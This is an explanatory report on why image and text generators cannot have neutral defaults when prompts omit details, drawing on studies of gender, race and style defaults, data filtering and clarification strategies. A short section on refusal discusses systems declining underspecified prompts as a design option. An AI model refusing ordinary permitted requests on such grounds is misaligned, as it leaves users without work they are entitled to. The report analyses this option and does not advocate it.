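# Why generative models cannot have neutral defaults for underspecified prompts

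## What does a generative model add when a prompt leaves details out?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion make pictures, while GPT and Claude mainly write text. Almost every prompt contains less detail than the output. Someone who types "a portrait of a judge" has not mentioned the judge's gender, age, dress or country, yet the picture will show most of these. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open details that the output will show or state. People disagree about how a system should fill in these details. Some hope for a neutral rule that would do so without taking anybody's side, while others argue that no such rule exists, because every way of choosing the details rests on some view of what matters.

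The five words of the prompt specify only a person, a judicial office and a portrait, which could be a painting or a photograph. The model has to supply the rest, including the apparent age, skin tone and expression of the face. Clothing suggests a country and narrows down the century. A horsehair wig suggests England, for example, and a plain black robe suggests the United States. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) categorized details that prompts omit, including lighting, texture, visual style, the objects that an event implies, the place and culture of the scene, and the position of the camera. Camera position can change how a subject comes across, and film-makers use low angles to make a subject look powerful. They also point out that English grammar does not require a writer to give the gender of the people in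 a scene. A prompt can even leave the number of people open. In the tests that *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) describes, image models illustrating positive values showed a lone figure in 89.0% of outputs, though the wording of the test prompts may have contributed.

An attribute is any detail that can take several values, and a default is the value, or mix of values, that a system supplies for an attribute the user has not mentioned. Most defaults are uncontroversial. For example, a user who asks for an image of a judge expects the judge to be clothed. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) applies a stricter standard and classes any attribute that the prompt does not imply as an "attribute hallucination", giving a male doctor in a white coat and a tall white wedding cake as examples. This definition depends heavily on what counts as implied, since a strict reading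 would cover the shadow under the judge's chin as well as the judge's gender.

### How the values get there

Most of the image models in the studies below are diffusion models. In training, the developer's software adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and the model removes it in steps, with the prompt guiding each step towards the kind of pictures that accompanied similar words in training. The noise and the regularities learned in training determine whatever the prompt leaves open. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey, explains that some versions of the procedure add no randomness after the starting noise. With those versions, repeating a prompt with the same starting noise gives the same judge, but changing the noise may give a different one.

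Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for where in the model unspecified details get filled in. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a separate classifier to label the results (as man or woman, for instance), and tested how well a simple statistical probe could predict the label from each layer's activity. Prediction worked better after the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, than after the cross-attention layers, which bring in the text. They hypothesize that the noise contains scattered, independent cues, such as hints of a hairstyle or lipstick, and that self-attention combines them into one consistent person. Their interventions partly supported this. Steering self-attention activity during generation shifted the gender mix far more than steering cross-attention activity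 did, but retraining the self-attention layers worked better than retraining the cross-attention layers only for gender, and worse for age and race.

They also found that the model's internal representation of a man it adds unasked differs from that of a man the user requested. Probes distinguished the two cases with 57% to 89% accuracy across eight attributes, where guessing would give 50%.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) measured when diffusion models fix the details of an image. For example, they started generation with the prompt "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway through to "a realistic photo of an old person", and checked whether the finished picture showed someone old. Repeating the test with the switch at each step showed how late a new instruction could still take effect.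 Across five models and about 800 descriptions, style, season, weather, time of day and colour were fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories later. In two of the older models, ethnicity could be changed later than the other demographic attributes. Newer models that use a design called rectified flow fixed nearly all of these details earlier. Unusual combinations, such as a male cashier or a female football player, required an earlier switch than common ones.

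This method shows when a detail stops responding to instructions, which need not be when the detail first takes shape. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) comes closer to showing when details form. It describes a language model trained to answer questions about the final picture from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium while the picture was still forming. Some questions concerned details that the prompt had left out, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was "capital letter a". At step 6 of 28, the language model answered 66.6% of these correctly, compared with 35.9% without access to the activity and 43.5% for a vision model looking at the unfinished image. So a good deal of unrequested detail is present before it can be seen in the image. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while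 accuracy on clothing, hair, texture and colour rose substantially in later steps. The colour result seems to conflict with Görgün and colleagues' finding that colour locks in early, but the two methods measure different things. Yamamoto and colleagues had no separate category for gender or ethnicity, so their study does not establish when the judge becomes a man or a woman. A wrong answer at step 6 may also mean only that the language model failed to extract a detail that was already there.

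A language model fills in unrequested details differently. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next probabilities. If a story has reached "The judge took off", the next word may be "his" or "her", and later sentences will mostly agree with that choice. Text can leave such details out more easily than a picture can.

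There is less evidence on text, but two papers show how models fill in missing details. In one, *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), models had to say who wrote a phrase that contained no clue to the writer's gender. Their default depended on the question as much as on the model. When they had to choose among "girl", "boy" and "non-binary", two models answered "girl" in 85% and 82% of cases, while another split almost evenly between "girl" and "boy". A fourth answered "non-binary" 60% of the time when asked to imagine a writer, and 33% when asked who had most likely written the phrase. Most of the models chose "can't tell" whenever that was an option.

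*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) concerns language models that play a user with a stated trait. The models filled in unstated preferences by association, so changing the trait also changed unrelated everyday choices. For example, a different attitude to time went with different preferences about sound feedback and page layout. Even when the models were told that the other preferences were neutral, between 37.7% and 76.3% of the test settings still showed a shift, depending on the model.

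### When the words mean nothing to the model

An extreme case is a prompt that gives the model almost nothing to go on. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise. The prompts included invented names, misspellings, web addresses, and ordinary Finnish and Tagalog words such as *hevonen* (horse) and *gubat* (forest). Midjourney returned a picture every time. Among the 520 results, the researchers identified ten images that recurred with only small variations across unrelated prompts. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be.

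Some of the resemblance arose because all 130 prompts used the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Other seeds produced other recurring images, with some shared motifs. The researchers therefore also searched 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made from short prompts, mostly with random seeds. They found 4,715 clusters of similar images with dissimilar prompts, containing about 4.8% of the images. That figure depends on their filters, and they warn against treating it as the share of such images across Midjourney. None of the original ten recurring images turned up in this search. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to generic regions of what it has learned, but this is a conjecture because they had no access to the model.

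Even so, the study shows that a model without instructions it recognises can produce a specific image rather than something blank or generic. Someone who types the Finnish word for horse may get a particular woman, in a particular light and style. People do not always notice the mismatch. In a survey, 48 participants rated their satisfaction at 2.4 out of 7 when shown an unrecognised prompt with its default image, against 4.6 for a picture that matched its prompt. But they gave 4.9 to another picture, which they saw with the original prompt, "raven", although the researchers had secretly replaced that word with a nonsense word before generating it.

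That study uses "default image" more narrowly than this report uses "default". The judge's robe is a default here even though Midjourney can interpret the word "judge".

### Outputs and targets

Each run starts from a new random draw, so we can't learn much about a system's default from one picture. It is more useful to look at the output distribution, which is how often each value of an attribute appears when the same prompt is run many times. If 100 portraits of a judge show 90 men and 10 women, the output distribution for gender presentation is 90% men and 10% women.

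Judging whether 90 to 10 is too many men requires a comparator, a second set of shares to compare with the output. A comparator becomes a target distribution when someone adopts it as the shares a system ought to produce. Zaleska and colleagues used a target distribution when they corrected their model; for race, they gave each of four categories a probability of 0.25. They measure bias as the straight-line distance between the comparator shares and the output shares. For a 90 to 10 output and an even comparator, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. If the comparator is also 90 to 10, the same pictures score zero. The formula does not supply the comparator, and finding a defensible one is a separate problem.

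### Six things "neutral" can mean

Researchers often apply the word to the prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial image generators, does so, while citing experiments in which generic masculine words led listeners to think of men even after instructions to take the words generically. A prompt that mentions no gender is neutral in an obvious sense, but it does not follow that anything produced from it is. Applied to a default, the word has at least six meanings in circulation:

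- Nothing added: the output contains only what the user asked for.
- Hands off: the developer trains the model and then leaves its outputs alone.
- Likely shares: every possible value appears as often as its probability warrants.
- Factual match: the judges in the pictures resemble the judges in the world.
- No group favoured: the output does not advantage one group over another.
- Beliefs untouched: the viewer comes away with the same idea of judges as before.

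These meanings of "neutral" can require different defaults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a country's judges are men, that 85% of the judges in the training pictures are men, and that the trained model draws a man 97% of the time. A developer who leaves the model alone accepts 97%. Matching what is likely might mean 85%, if the training pictures are the measure of what is likely, while matching the facts means 70%. Favouring no group might mean 50%. The share that leaves a viewer's beliefs unchanged depends on what the viewer already believed. Adding nothing gives no percentage, because it requires a picture that doesn't show whether the judge is a man. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a default is neutral or biased.

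### The argument in premises

The case against neutral defaults runs as follows.

1. A system that answers an underspecified prompt with a picture or a text must supply some details that the prompt left open.
2. Any way of supplying them follows some rule.
3. Every such rule favours some values of the attribute, or some people's interests, over others.
4. Therefore no default is neutral, and adopting or keeping one is a value choice.

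A "rule" in the second premise is anything that yields one output distribution rather than another, even if nobody wrote it down or intended it. A trained model together with its random draw is a rule in this sense, and so is a coin toss.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates it by comparing bias to the vantage point of a photograph, which nobody can fully erase because the camera has to be somewhere. That is an analogy, and the premise needs support case by case. The "or" in the premise also matters, because an even split between men and women gives neither a larger share, so anyone who denies that the split is neutral has to name the interests it serves.

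Because "neutral" has six senses, the claim that generative models cannot have neutral defaults can be read in several ways. The version worth testing is that each candidate for a neutral rule either cannot provide the neutrality it is meant to provide, or does provide it but still leaves someone to decide why that kind of neutrality should count. The claim cannot mean that no default is neutral in any sense, since a developer can achieve hands-off neutrality by doing nothing. If it means only that no default is neutral in all six senses at once, it is much easier to defend but much less interesting.

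## Can an output leave the missing details open?

The argument's first premise is that a system answering an underspecified prompt has to supply some of the missing details. If it could leave them all open, it would be neutral in the "nothing added" sense and would have no default. A system could try to do this by making a picture vague, leaving the details out of a text, returning several versions, asking the user a question or declining to answer.

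### Vague pictures

Something like the premise goes back to the philosopher George Berkeley's *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), which attacked the view that the mind can form an idea of a man in general. Berkeley was answering John Locke, who had described the general idea of a triangle as neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". Berkeley said he could form no such idea. Any man he imagined was white, black or tawny, straight or crooked, and tall, short or middle-sized. He could picture a hand without the body, but it always had a particular shape and colour.

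Berkeley was writing about ideas, and his claim is too strong when applied to pictures. A stick figure leaves out whether the person is a man or a woman, rather than blurring or covering that detail. A black silhouette shows no skin tone, and a picture of a judge from behind shows no facial expression. Philosophers who think that mental images work like pictures have used the stick figure to answer critics who say that mental images can be indefinite while pictures cannot.

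How much a picture has to show depends on what kind of picture it is. Lopes (1996), in *Understanding Pictures*, argues that there are many ways of picturing the world, from Australian "x-ray" pictures to cubist collages, and that each draws attention to different features of its subject. But *Explaining Depiction*, a paper in the philosophy of pictures, includes among the facts a theory of pictures ought to explain that anything depicted has some "reasonably determinate" properties and that every picture shows its subject from some point of view. Ingres painted Louis-François Bertin from the front, while Magritte painted some of his self-portraits from behind. A painter can leave the judge's beard undecided by painting the judge from behind, but that settles the viewpoint, and any beard the painter does show must be of some particular kind.

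Berkeley also suggested another way a particular thing can be general. A geometer who draws a black line an inch long and shows how to cut it in half has shown how to cut any line in half, because the proof doesn't depend on the line's length or colour. Someone looking at a right-angled triangle can also consider it "merely as triangular". By analogy, the system could draw one particular judge and leave viewers to take the picture as standing for any judge.

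This works in geometry because anyone can read the proof and check that it never uses the right angle. A portrait has no such proof, and nothing in it shows that the robe matters and the face doesn't. A caption such as "one example of a judge" would be easy to add, but people probably wouldn't follow it. In the experiments mentioned earlier, listeners thought of men even after being told to take masculine words generically. Those experiments tested words, though, and captions on pictures might work better.

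### Ambiguity in, ambiguity out

Hutchinson and colleagues turned the vague picture into a design strategy called "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". Under this strategy, a picture is better, other things being equal, if it fits every situation that the prompt fits and no others. A picture of the judge should therefore fit a man or a woman, in Kenya or in Canada, this year or in 1750, equally well. The researchers suggest blurring background details that the prompt doesn't mention, drawing stick figures to avoid showing physical features associated with particular social groups, and turning figures away from the viewer.

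Leaving the missing details open gives the user a worse picture. A picture of a closed courtroom door would leave everything about the judge open, but it would not be a portrait of a judge. Someone who asks for a portrait presumably wants to see a face, and Hutchinson and colleagues point out that portraits commonly show the face even though descriptions often don't mention it.

The strategy also can't leave every detail open at once. If the prompt doesn't specify a visual style, a system that draws a stick figure to leave gender open has still chosen a style. Its designers have decided that leaving gender open matters more than leaving style open. Most people would probably agree, but this is still a judgement about what matters, and an illustrator might see it differently.

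Some ambiguities have no visual equivalent. In "The man picked up the bat", the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and an ordinary picture has to show one or the other unless it hides the bat. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that turning a verbal ambiguity into a visual one is often extremely hard or impossible.

### Ambiguity in, diversity out

Their other strategy, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", returns a set of pictures that differ in the ways the prompt allows. Two pictures are enough for the two kinds of bat. For "a boss", the set would show many different people. They expect this strategy to be more practical wherever an application can display more than one image. They also note that a system could combine the two strategies by showing some varied faces and some stick figures. Under both strategies, the pictures should still match what the prompt specifies.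 A request for "eight tall buildings" should produce a view in which the user can count eight.

They admit that it is hard to measure diversity in a socially appropriate way and to decide which possibilities to include at all. The second difficulty is serious even if a prompt leaves just ten attributes open and each has only two possible values, because that gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A grid of four pictures can show every combination of just two attributes. Somebody has to choose those two, and the other eight will vary by accident or not at all. For example, four judges who differ in gender and skin tone may all wear American robes and sit in the same warm light. Whether the values should get equal shares of the grid is a separate question, discussed later.

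A set of pictures has an advantage over a single picture because the user can see that there was a choice to make. But this only helps if someone looks at the set. If a program requests illustrations automatically and uses the first one, the order of the set determines the default.

### Saying less in words

Text can leave out far more detail than a realistic picture. The sentence "The judge put on their robe and read the verdict" doesn't specify the judge's name, gender, age or skin tone. Berkeley similarly observed that the definition of a triangle doesn't specify whether it is large or small, or black or white. Any drawn triangle, however, has some size and colour.

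Leaving details out of a text also has drawbacks. A long story about a judge with no name, age or past may feel thin, and some readers will take singular "they" for a plural or for a sign that the judge is non-binary. Readers may also supply a gender themselves. But a portrait loses much more without a face, and an explanation of what judges do hardly needs to mention gender. Language models can withhold such details when the task lets them. For example, most of the models that were asked who wrote a phrase answered "can't tell" once that was an option.

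Even a short factual answer has to be in some language, with some spelling and level of formality. The language then determines which other details the writer can leave out. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". In French, the noun *juge* is the same for men and women, but "a judge" is either *un juge* or *une juge*. A French writer can often avoid the problem by switching to the plural *les juges*, but then the sentence is no longer about one judge.

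### Two translations instead of one

Translation makes the problem hard to avoid, because the translator can't write about something else. Google Translate used to give only one translation. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explains that the service rendered the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as masculine and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" as feminine. When Google announced the change, it acknowledged that its translations also tended to be masculine for "strong" and feminine for "beautiful".

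In December 2018 the service began to show both feminine and masculine translations for Turkish sentences such as *o bir doktor*, and for single English words such as "surgeon" when translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. For Turkish, the software first had to detect that a sentence left gender open. It couldn't just look for the pronoun, because Turkish often drops it. *Biliyor mu?* means "does she know?" or "does he know?" but has no pronoun. The software then requested a feminine, a masculine and an unmarked translation, and displayed the gendered pair only if the two differed only in gender. If one version had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw a single default translation. Johnson estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries qualified for two translations, and that the system showed both for only around 60% of those.

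*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a later version that reverses the procedure. It translates first, then checks whether the translation has introduced a gender and, if so, rewrites the sentence with the other gender. The post defines bias as choosing a gender when the source text leaves it unspecified. By that measure, the earlier version removed 60% of the original bias for Turkish, and the later version removed 95%. For Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, the later version removed at least 90%.

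That definition is close to the "nothing added" sense of neutral, applied only to gender. It treats a pair of translations as making no gender choice, even though each translation makes one. This seems reasonable, because a user who sees both can tell that the Turkish didn't specify a gender. The user also gets the information needed to choose between them, which a single translation with "he" would have hidden.

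Google still had to make several choices. It offered only feminine and masculine translations, and its 2018 post left non-binary gender for future work. A single English sentence, "they are a doctor", could have left gender open, with some risk of confusion. Google also chose to offer alternatives for gender but not for other details that Turkish leaves unstated. Turkish has no definite article, so a translator may have to choose between "a judge" and "the judge" with little help from the original, and few users would want two translations each time that happened.

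An output that shows both translations must still put one first. Google explains on a help page that it orders them alphabetically by gender label, which in English puts feminine before masculine. The rule isn't based on anything about women or men, so it is about as close to neutral as a fixed order can be, but English users still always see the feminine form first. With the German labels *männlich* and *weiblich*, the same rule would put the masculine form first. Shuffling the order would remove this pattern, but users would no longer know where to find each form.

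According to the same page, when the service has a translation for only one gender although others are possible, the user may see the message "Gender-specific translations are limited". As with the caption under the portrait, the user still gets the default but learns that it is one.

### Asking the user

Asking a question lets the person who wants the picture decide. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as deciding which questions are worth a user's time. It defines the value of a question as the expected quality of the best result after hearing the answer, minus the expected quality of the best result without asking.

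Suppose a user would rate a portrait of a judge 10 if the judge has the gender they had in mind and 4 if not, and the system assigns a 70% probability to a man (these numbers are invented). If it draws a man without asking, the expected rating is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If it asks first, the rating is 10, so asking adds 1.8 points, before subtracting the bother of answering. If the user doesn't mind either way, asking adds nothing. M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family having breakfast, where the type of wood in the table may be trivial unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

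An assistant, the small language model Qwen3-8B, was trained to ask good questions using very detailed descriptions that people had written of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details and scored their importance. A random draw that favoured important details then hid between 1 and 15 details, and a second language model turned the rest into an ordinary-sounding request. The assistant questioned a simulated user that had the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it included in its final description of the image. With one question per hidden detail and a simulated user who answered everything, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When the assistants had to guess without asking, they recovered between 13.6% and 18.2%.

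The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt meant to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15, before the system produced a single image. With the trained assistant, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions also brought the image closer to the photograph, by an average of 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. These gains are small, though participants' first prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words.

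Asking the user questions takes longer than generating a picture of a judge from a five-word prompt. A typical round took about seven minutes, including writing the prompt, and the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained one's. Participants could also look at the picture they were trying to produce, which most users can't do. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may be uncertain or still changing, and that people sometimes want the assistant to decide. Someone who has never thought about the judge's age may form a preference on hearing the question, and the question's wording could influence that preference.

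Asking questions also leaves most details unspecified. Three answers could settle the judge's gender, country and century, but the model would still have to choose the age, skin tone, expression, pose and lighting. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop questioning the simulated users, they tended to stop too early and recovered, on average, 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details than when they asked one question per detail.

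Which questions the assistant asks depends on whose satisfaction counts, and M R and colleagues count only the user's. If every user would be content with any judge, asking about gender has no value, and the assistant can draw men every time and still meet the standard it was trained on. Someone who cares how the pictures look in aggregate would want a different standard. Weighting the details by importance, as estimated by a language model, made almost no difference to the researchers' results, but the weighted and unweighted versions both measure how well the assistant serves the person asking.

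Even a long list of possible questions has gaps. Yamamoto and colleagues had a language model write prompts with details missing, and their instructions gave nine examples of attributes to leave out, including gender, ethnicity, hair colour, viewpoint and time of day. The list was sensible for their purpose, but an assistant that asked only about those attributes would never ask which country's court the judge sits in.

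The form of the question matters too. According to M R and colleagues, one earlier system let users edit a graph of the software's current assumptions about the scene, and another used yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions, since these take different amounts of effort to answer. A multiple-choice list is quick to use, but somebody has to write the options and put one of them at the top. An editable graph lets users correct only the details they care about, but its starting values are defaults, which remain wherever the user doesn't check them.

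Some systems are explicitly designed to fill in missing details without asking the user. In *Lens* (2026), a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model generates an image. The rewriter's instructions forbid it to ask questions or offer more than one option, but allow it to add "reasonable visual details" that help make the image concrete and coherent. The rewriter determines which details are reasonable.

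### Refusing

A system that refuses to draw the judge adds no details. This doesn't contradict the first premise, which concerns systems that answer with a picture or a text. But refusing every underspecified prompt is unworkable, because almost every prompt is underspecified. Refusing only some requires a view about which gaps are serious. If the system declines "a portrait of a judge" and accepts "a portrait of a horse", its designers have decided that the judge's missing details matter more than the horse's.

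Hutchinson and colleagues propose refusal for the narrower purpose of avoiding images that are likely to be harmful or offensive. They also explain why this is difficult for underspecified prompts. The words "an angry person" are harmless and so is a portrait of a Black woman, but a system that answers the words with the portrait may reproduce a stereotype. A filter has to examine the two together, so the model must draw someone before the filter can check the image. If the software then tries again with new noise, it still has a default, which is the original output distribution without the results that the filter's author chose to exclude.

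### How much of the premise survives

A single realistic picture of a person cannot leave most of the missing details open and still do what the user asked. It can hide any one of them, but only by settling something else, such as the viewpoint or the lighting.

The premise that an output must fill in missing details is much weaker for text. Text has to specify only what the grammar requires and the task needs, and an English paragraph about a judge may not have to specify gender or skin tone. This makes defaults in text harder to excuse. A model that writes "he" in such a paragraph could usually have written something else, whereas an image model asked for a realistic face had to give it some skin tone.

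The premise that an output must supply the missing details can be false of a set of outputs, even when it is true of each one. A pair of translations, for example, can leave the doctor's gender open even though each sentence specifies it. The designers still have to choose which attributes vary, which values appear and in what order, and they face much the same choices if the system asks questions. The premise should therefore be that a system answering an underspecified prompt must either supply the missing details or select which of them to withhold, vary or ask about.

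The reworded premise still leaves a rule to examine, but perhaps one that few people would object to. Someone who complained that Google Translate always gave "he is a doctor" might not mind if it listed the "he" and "she" translations in alphabetical order.

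## Is it neutral to reproduce the training data?

One rule that might be neutral is to train the model and then leave its outputs alone. There is a good case for this "hands off" neutrality. A developer who collects what people have already photographed, drawn and written adds no opinion about judges. If most of the judges in those pictures are men, that reflects what millions of people chose to publish, and none of them set the proportion. A correction would replace this combined record with the preferences of a few employees. Leaving the model alone also treats every attribute the same way, so nobody has to explain why gender deserves correcting and robes don't. Dictionary-makers often defend their work similarly, saying that they record how people use words rather than tell them how to use them.

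There is also evidence that models pass on much of what is in their data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of people in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They measured how often men and women appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories of people. A linear formula based on these counts accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The rest could also come from the data rather than from developers' choices, because these counts would miss more complicated patterns even if a model copied its data perfectly.

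The position is therefore right that much of a default comes from the training data. But it also depends on the developer having found that data, and developers make many decisions before a training dataset exists.

### Collecting and filtering

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how LAION, the non-profit behind that collection, built a larger one called LAION-5B. LAION took 5.86 billion images from web pages that another non-profit, Common Crawl, had archived, along with the "alternative text" that described each image on its page. It then made a smaller collection, LAION-Aesthetics, by keeping only images with English captions and a high enough score from a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. About 1.2 billion images passed, and Stability AI used them to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion.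 The language requirement would exclude a photograph of a Brazilian judge with a Portuguese caption, however attractive it was.

The attractiveness scores used to train the program came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. To see which images the program scored higher, Taylor and colleagues compared images above and below a stricter cut-off that researchers often use. Captions mentioning women were more common above the cut-off than expected by chance, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Of the captions for the roughly 625,000 images above it, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", 20 mentioned lesbians, and none contained "non-binary".

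They also ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. At a slightly lower cut-off, 3,284 of these passed, but none of the 6,191 from the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas did. The program may score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, which would explain part of the difference. In a second art collection, none of 4,968 abstract paintings passed, so a filter like this helps to determine which styles a model learns, as well as who appears in its pictures.

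Before training DALL·E 2, an image model released in 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women, and the second drew men almost exclusively. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the full dataset might show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased.

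Those percentages can't explain the all-male CEOs by themselves. If "man" and "woman" had started out equally common, cuts of that size would leave "woman" with about 48% of the mentions. The filters probably removed more pictures of women in some categories than in others, or the model magnified a small difference. For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and relied more on narrow ones. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the bias against generating women.

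If the aim is to reproduce what people have published, it is also unclear how to count duplicates. A portrait of a famous judge that appears on a thousand websites could count a thousand times or once. OpenAI removed near-identical images so that DALL·E 2 would not reproduce them, which reduced the collection by almost a quarter.

A developer can't avoid these decisions by filtering nothing. Researchers found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and no responsible company would train on them to stay neutral.

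### Captions, weights and ratings

Captions can change a default without any change to the pictures. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of judges, half of them women, and the captions mention gender for 40 of the women but only 10 of the men. Of the 50 pictures whose captions just say "judge", 40 show men. A model that learned mainly from these plain captions would draw a man about 80% of the time when someone asked for a judge, although the collection is evenly split. Both 50% and 80% accurately describe the data. If the developer replaced the captions with ones that never mentioned gender, the default would move towards 50%.

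Something similar may happen with race. Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning Caucasians or Europeans were less common among the high-scoring images than captions mentioning Asians or Africans. They point out that this could mean the program gives higher scores to pictures of Asians and Africans, or that people rarely mention whiteness in captions.

Many image models use a separately trained text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on sets of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person, a man or a woman. The images of "a person" were more similar to those of "a man" than to those of "a woman", and so were the encoder's numbers, which are computed before image generation begins. The difference in the encoder's numbers was small. On a scale where 1 means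 identical, "person" scored 0.931 with "man" and 0.909 with "woman" in the oldest version, and 0.982 and 0.980 in the other two. A developer who uses an existing encoder still takes on associations from somebody else's training data.

OpenAI tried to repair the damage from its filters by weighting the remaining images. In its example, a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a collection with equal numbers of each. This leaves two cats for every dog, so counting each dog twice in training restores the balance. To weight its own dataset, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate how many times as likely each image was to come from the unfiltered collection as from the filtered one. An image that was four times as likely received a weight of 4. After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their levels before filtering.

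This is probably as close as a developer has come to treating its data as the standard. OpenAI took the unfiltered collection as its target distribution and explicitly put off dealing with the biases in it. But restoring the collection completely would have meant undoing the filters. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple, so that it would detect broad categories of image without relearning exactly what the filters removed. In effect, the company treated the loss of violent pictures as the purpose of the filters and the loss of pictures of women as a side effect. That distinction isn't in the data, though almost everyone would agree with it. OpenAI later adopted another target. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a step that made the people in DALL·E 2's pictures more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't mention race or gender.

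After the main training, developers often train a model further on examples that people liked. The highest-scoring part of LAION-Aesthetics is popular for this, and researchers also use the scoring program to judge finished images, so the same raters' taste can affect several stages of development. With language models, raters typically compare two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the one they preferred. Raters who find "he" natural in a story about a bear will push the default toward "he", even if nobody asked them about gender.

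### What current systems produce

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* covers 3,200 pictures generated in early 2026 by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, with 400 from each model for each of four prompts. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Software classified 95.9% of the people from Gemini and 96.9% of those from GPT as white. Women made up 93.7% of the people from Gemini and 29.4% of those from GPT. Gemini's share of women stayed above 86% for every prompt, while GPT's was 0.8% for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone".

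The racial figures depend on rather crude categories. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people sort LAION-400M images by apparent race, they agreed at only 0.654, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The racial labels also understate how much the two commercial systems differed in skin tone. For "a person", 53.5% of Gemini's faces and 5.5% of GPT's were in the third of six steps on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark. Make-up may explain some of that difference, since the women in the pictures often wore blush.

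*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of open models, found more agreement. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts about people in everyday activities, places and jobs, or next to ordinary objects, without mentioning gender. Each of five models made 200 pictures per prompt, 40 for each of five wordings such as "a person" and "a colleague". The researchers removed pictures with nobody in them, with no identifiable gender or with both men and women, as well as prompts with too few usable pictures. This left 2,293,295 pictures.

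All five models drew more men than women overall, and their proportions were broadly similar to one another across the prompts. Women made up about 88% of the people looking after babies and 96% of those in nursing jobs, but 3% of those mowing lawns and almost none of the installers. Changing "a person" to "someone" or "a colleague" made no significant difference, though it did with GPT Image 1.5. But the five models are not independent, since three are versions of Stable Diffusion and two are versions of Flux.

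In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for demographic defaults in pictures of objects. They used five models to make 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and teddy bears. Some prompts named only the object, while others added one of nine demographic groups, as in "car for women". They recorded details such as colour and shape, and scored how much each group's pictures differed from the plain ones, from 0 (the same mix of details) to 1 (no overlap). On average, the plain pictures were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). The closest group was middle-aged people for GPT Image-1 and Imagen 4, white people for Flux 2 Pro, and men for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL.

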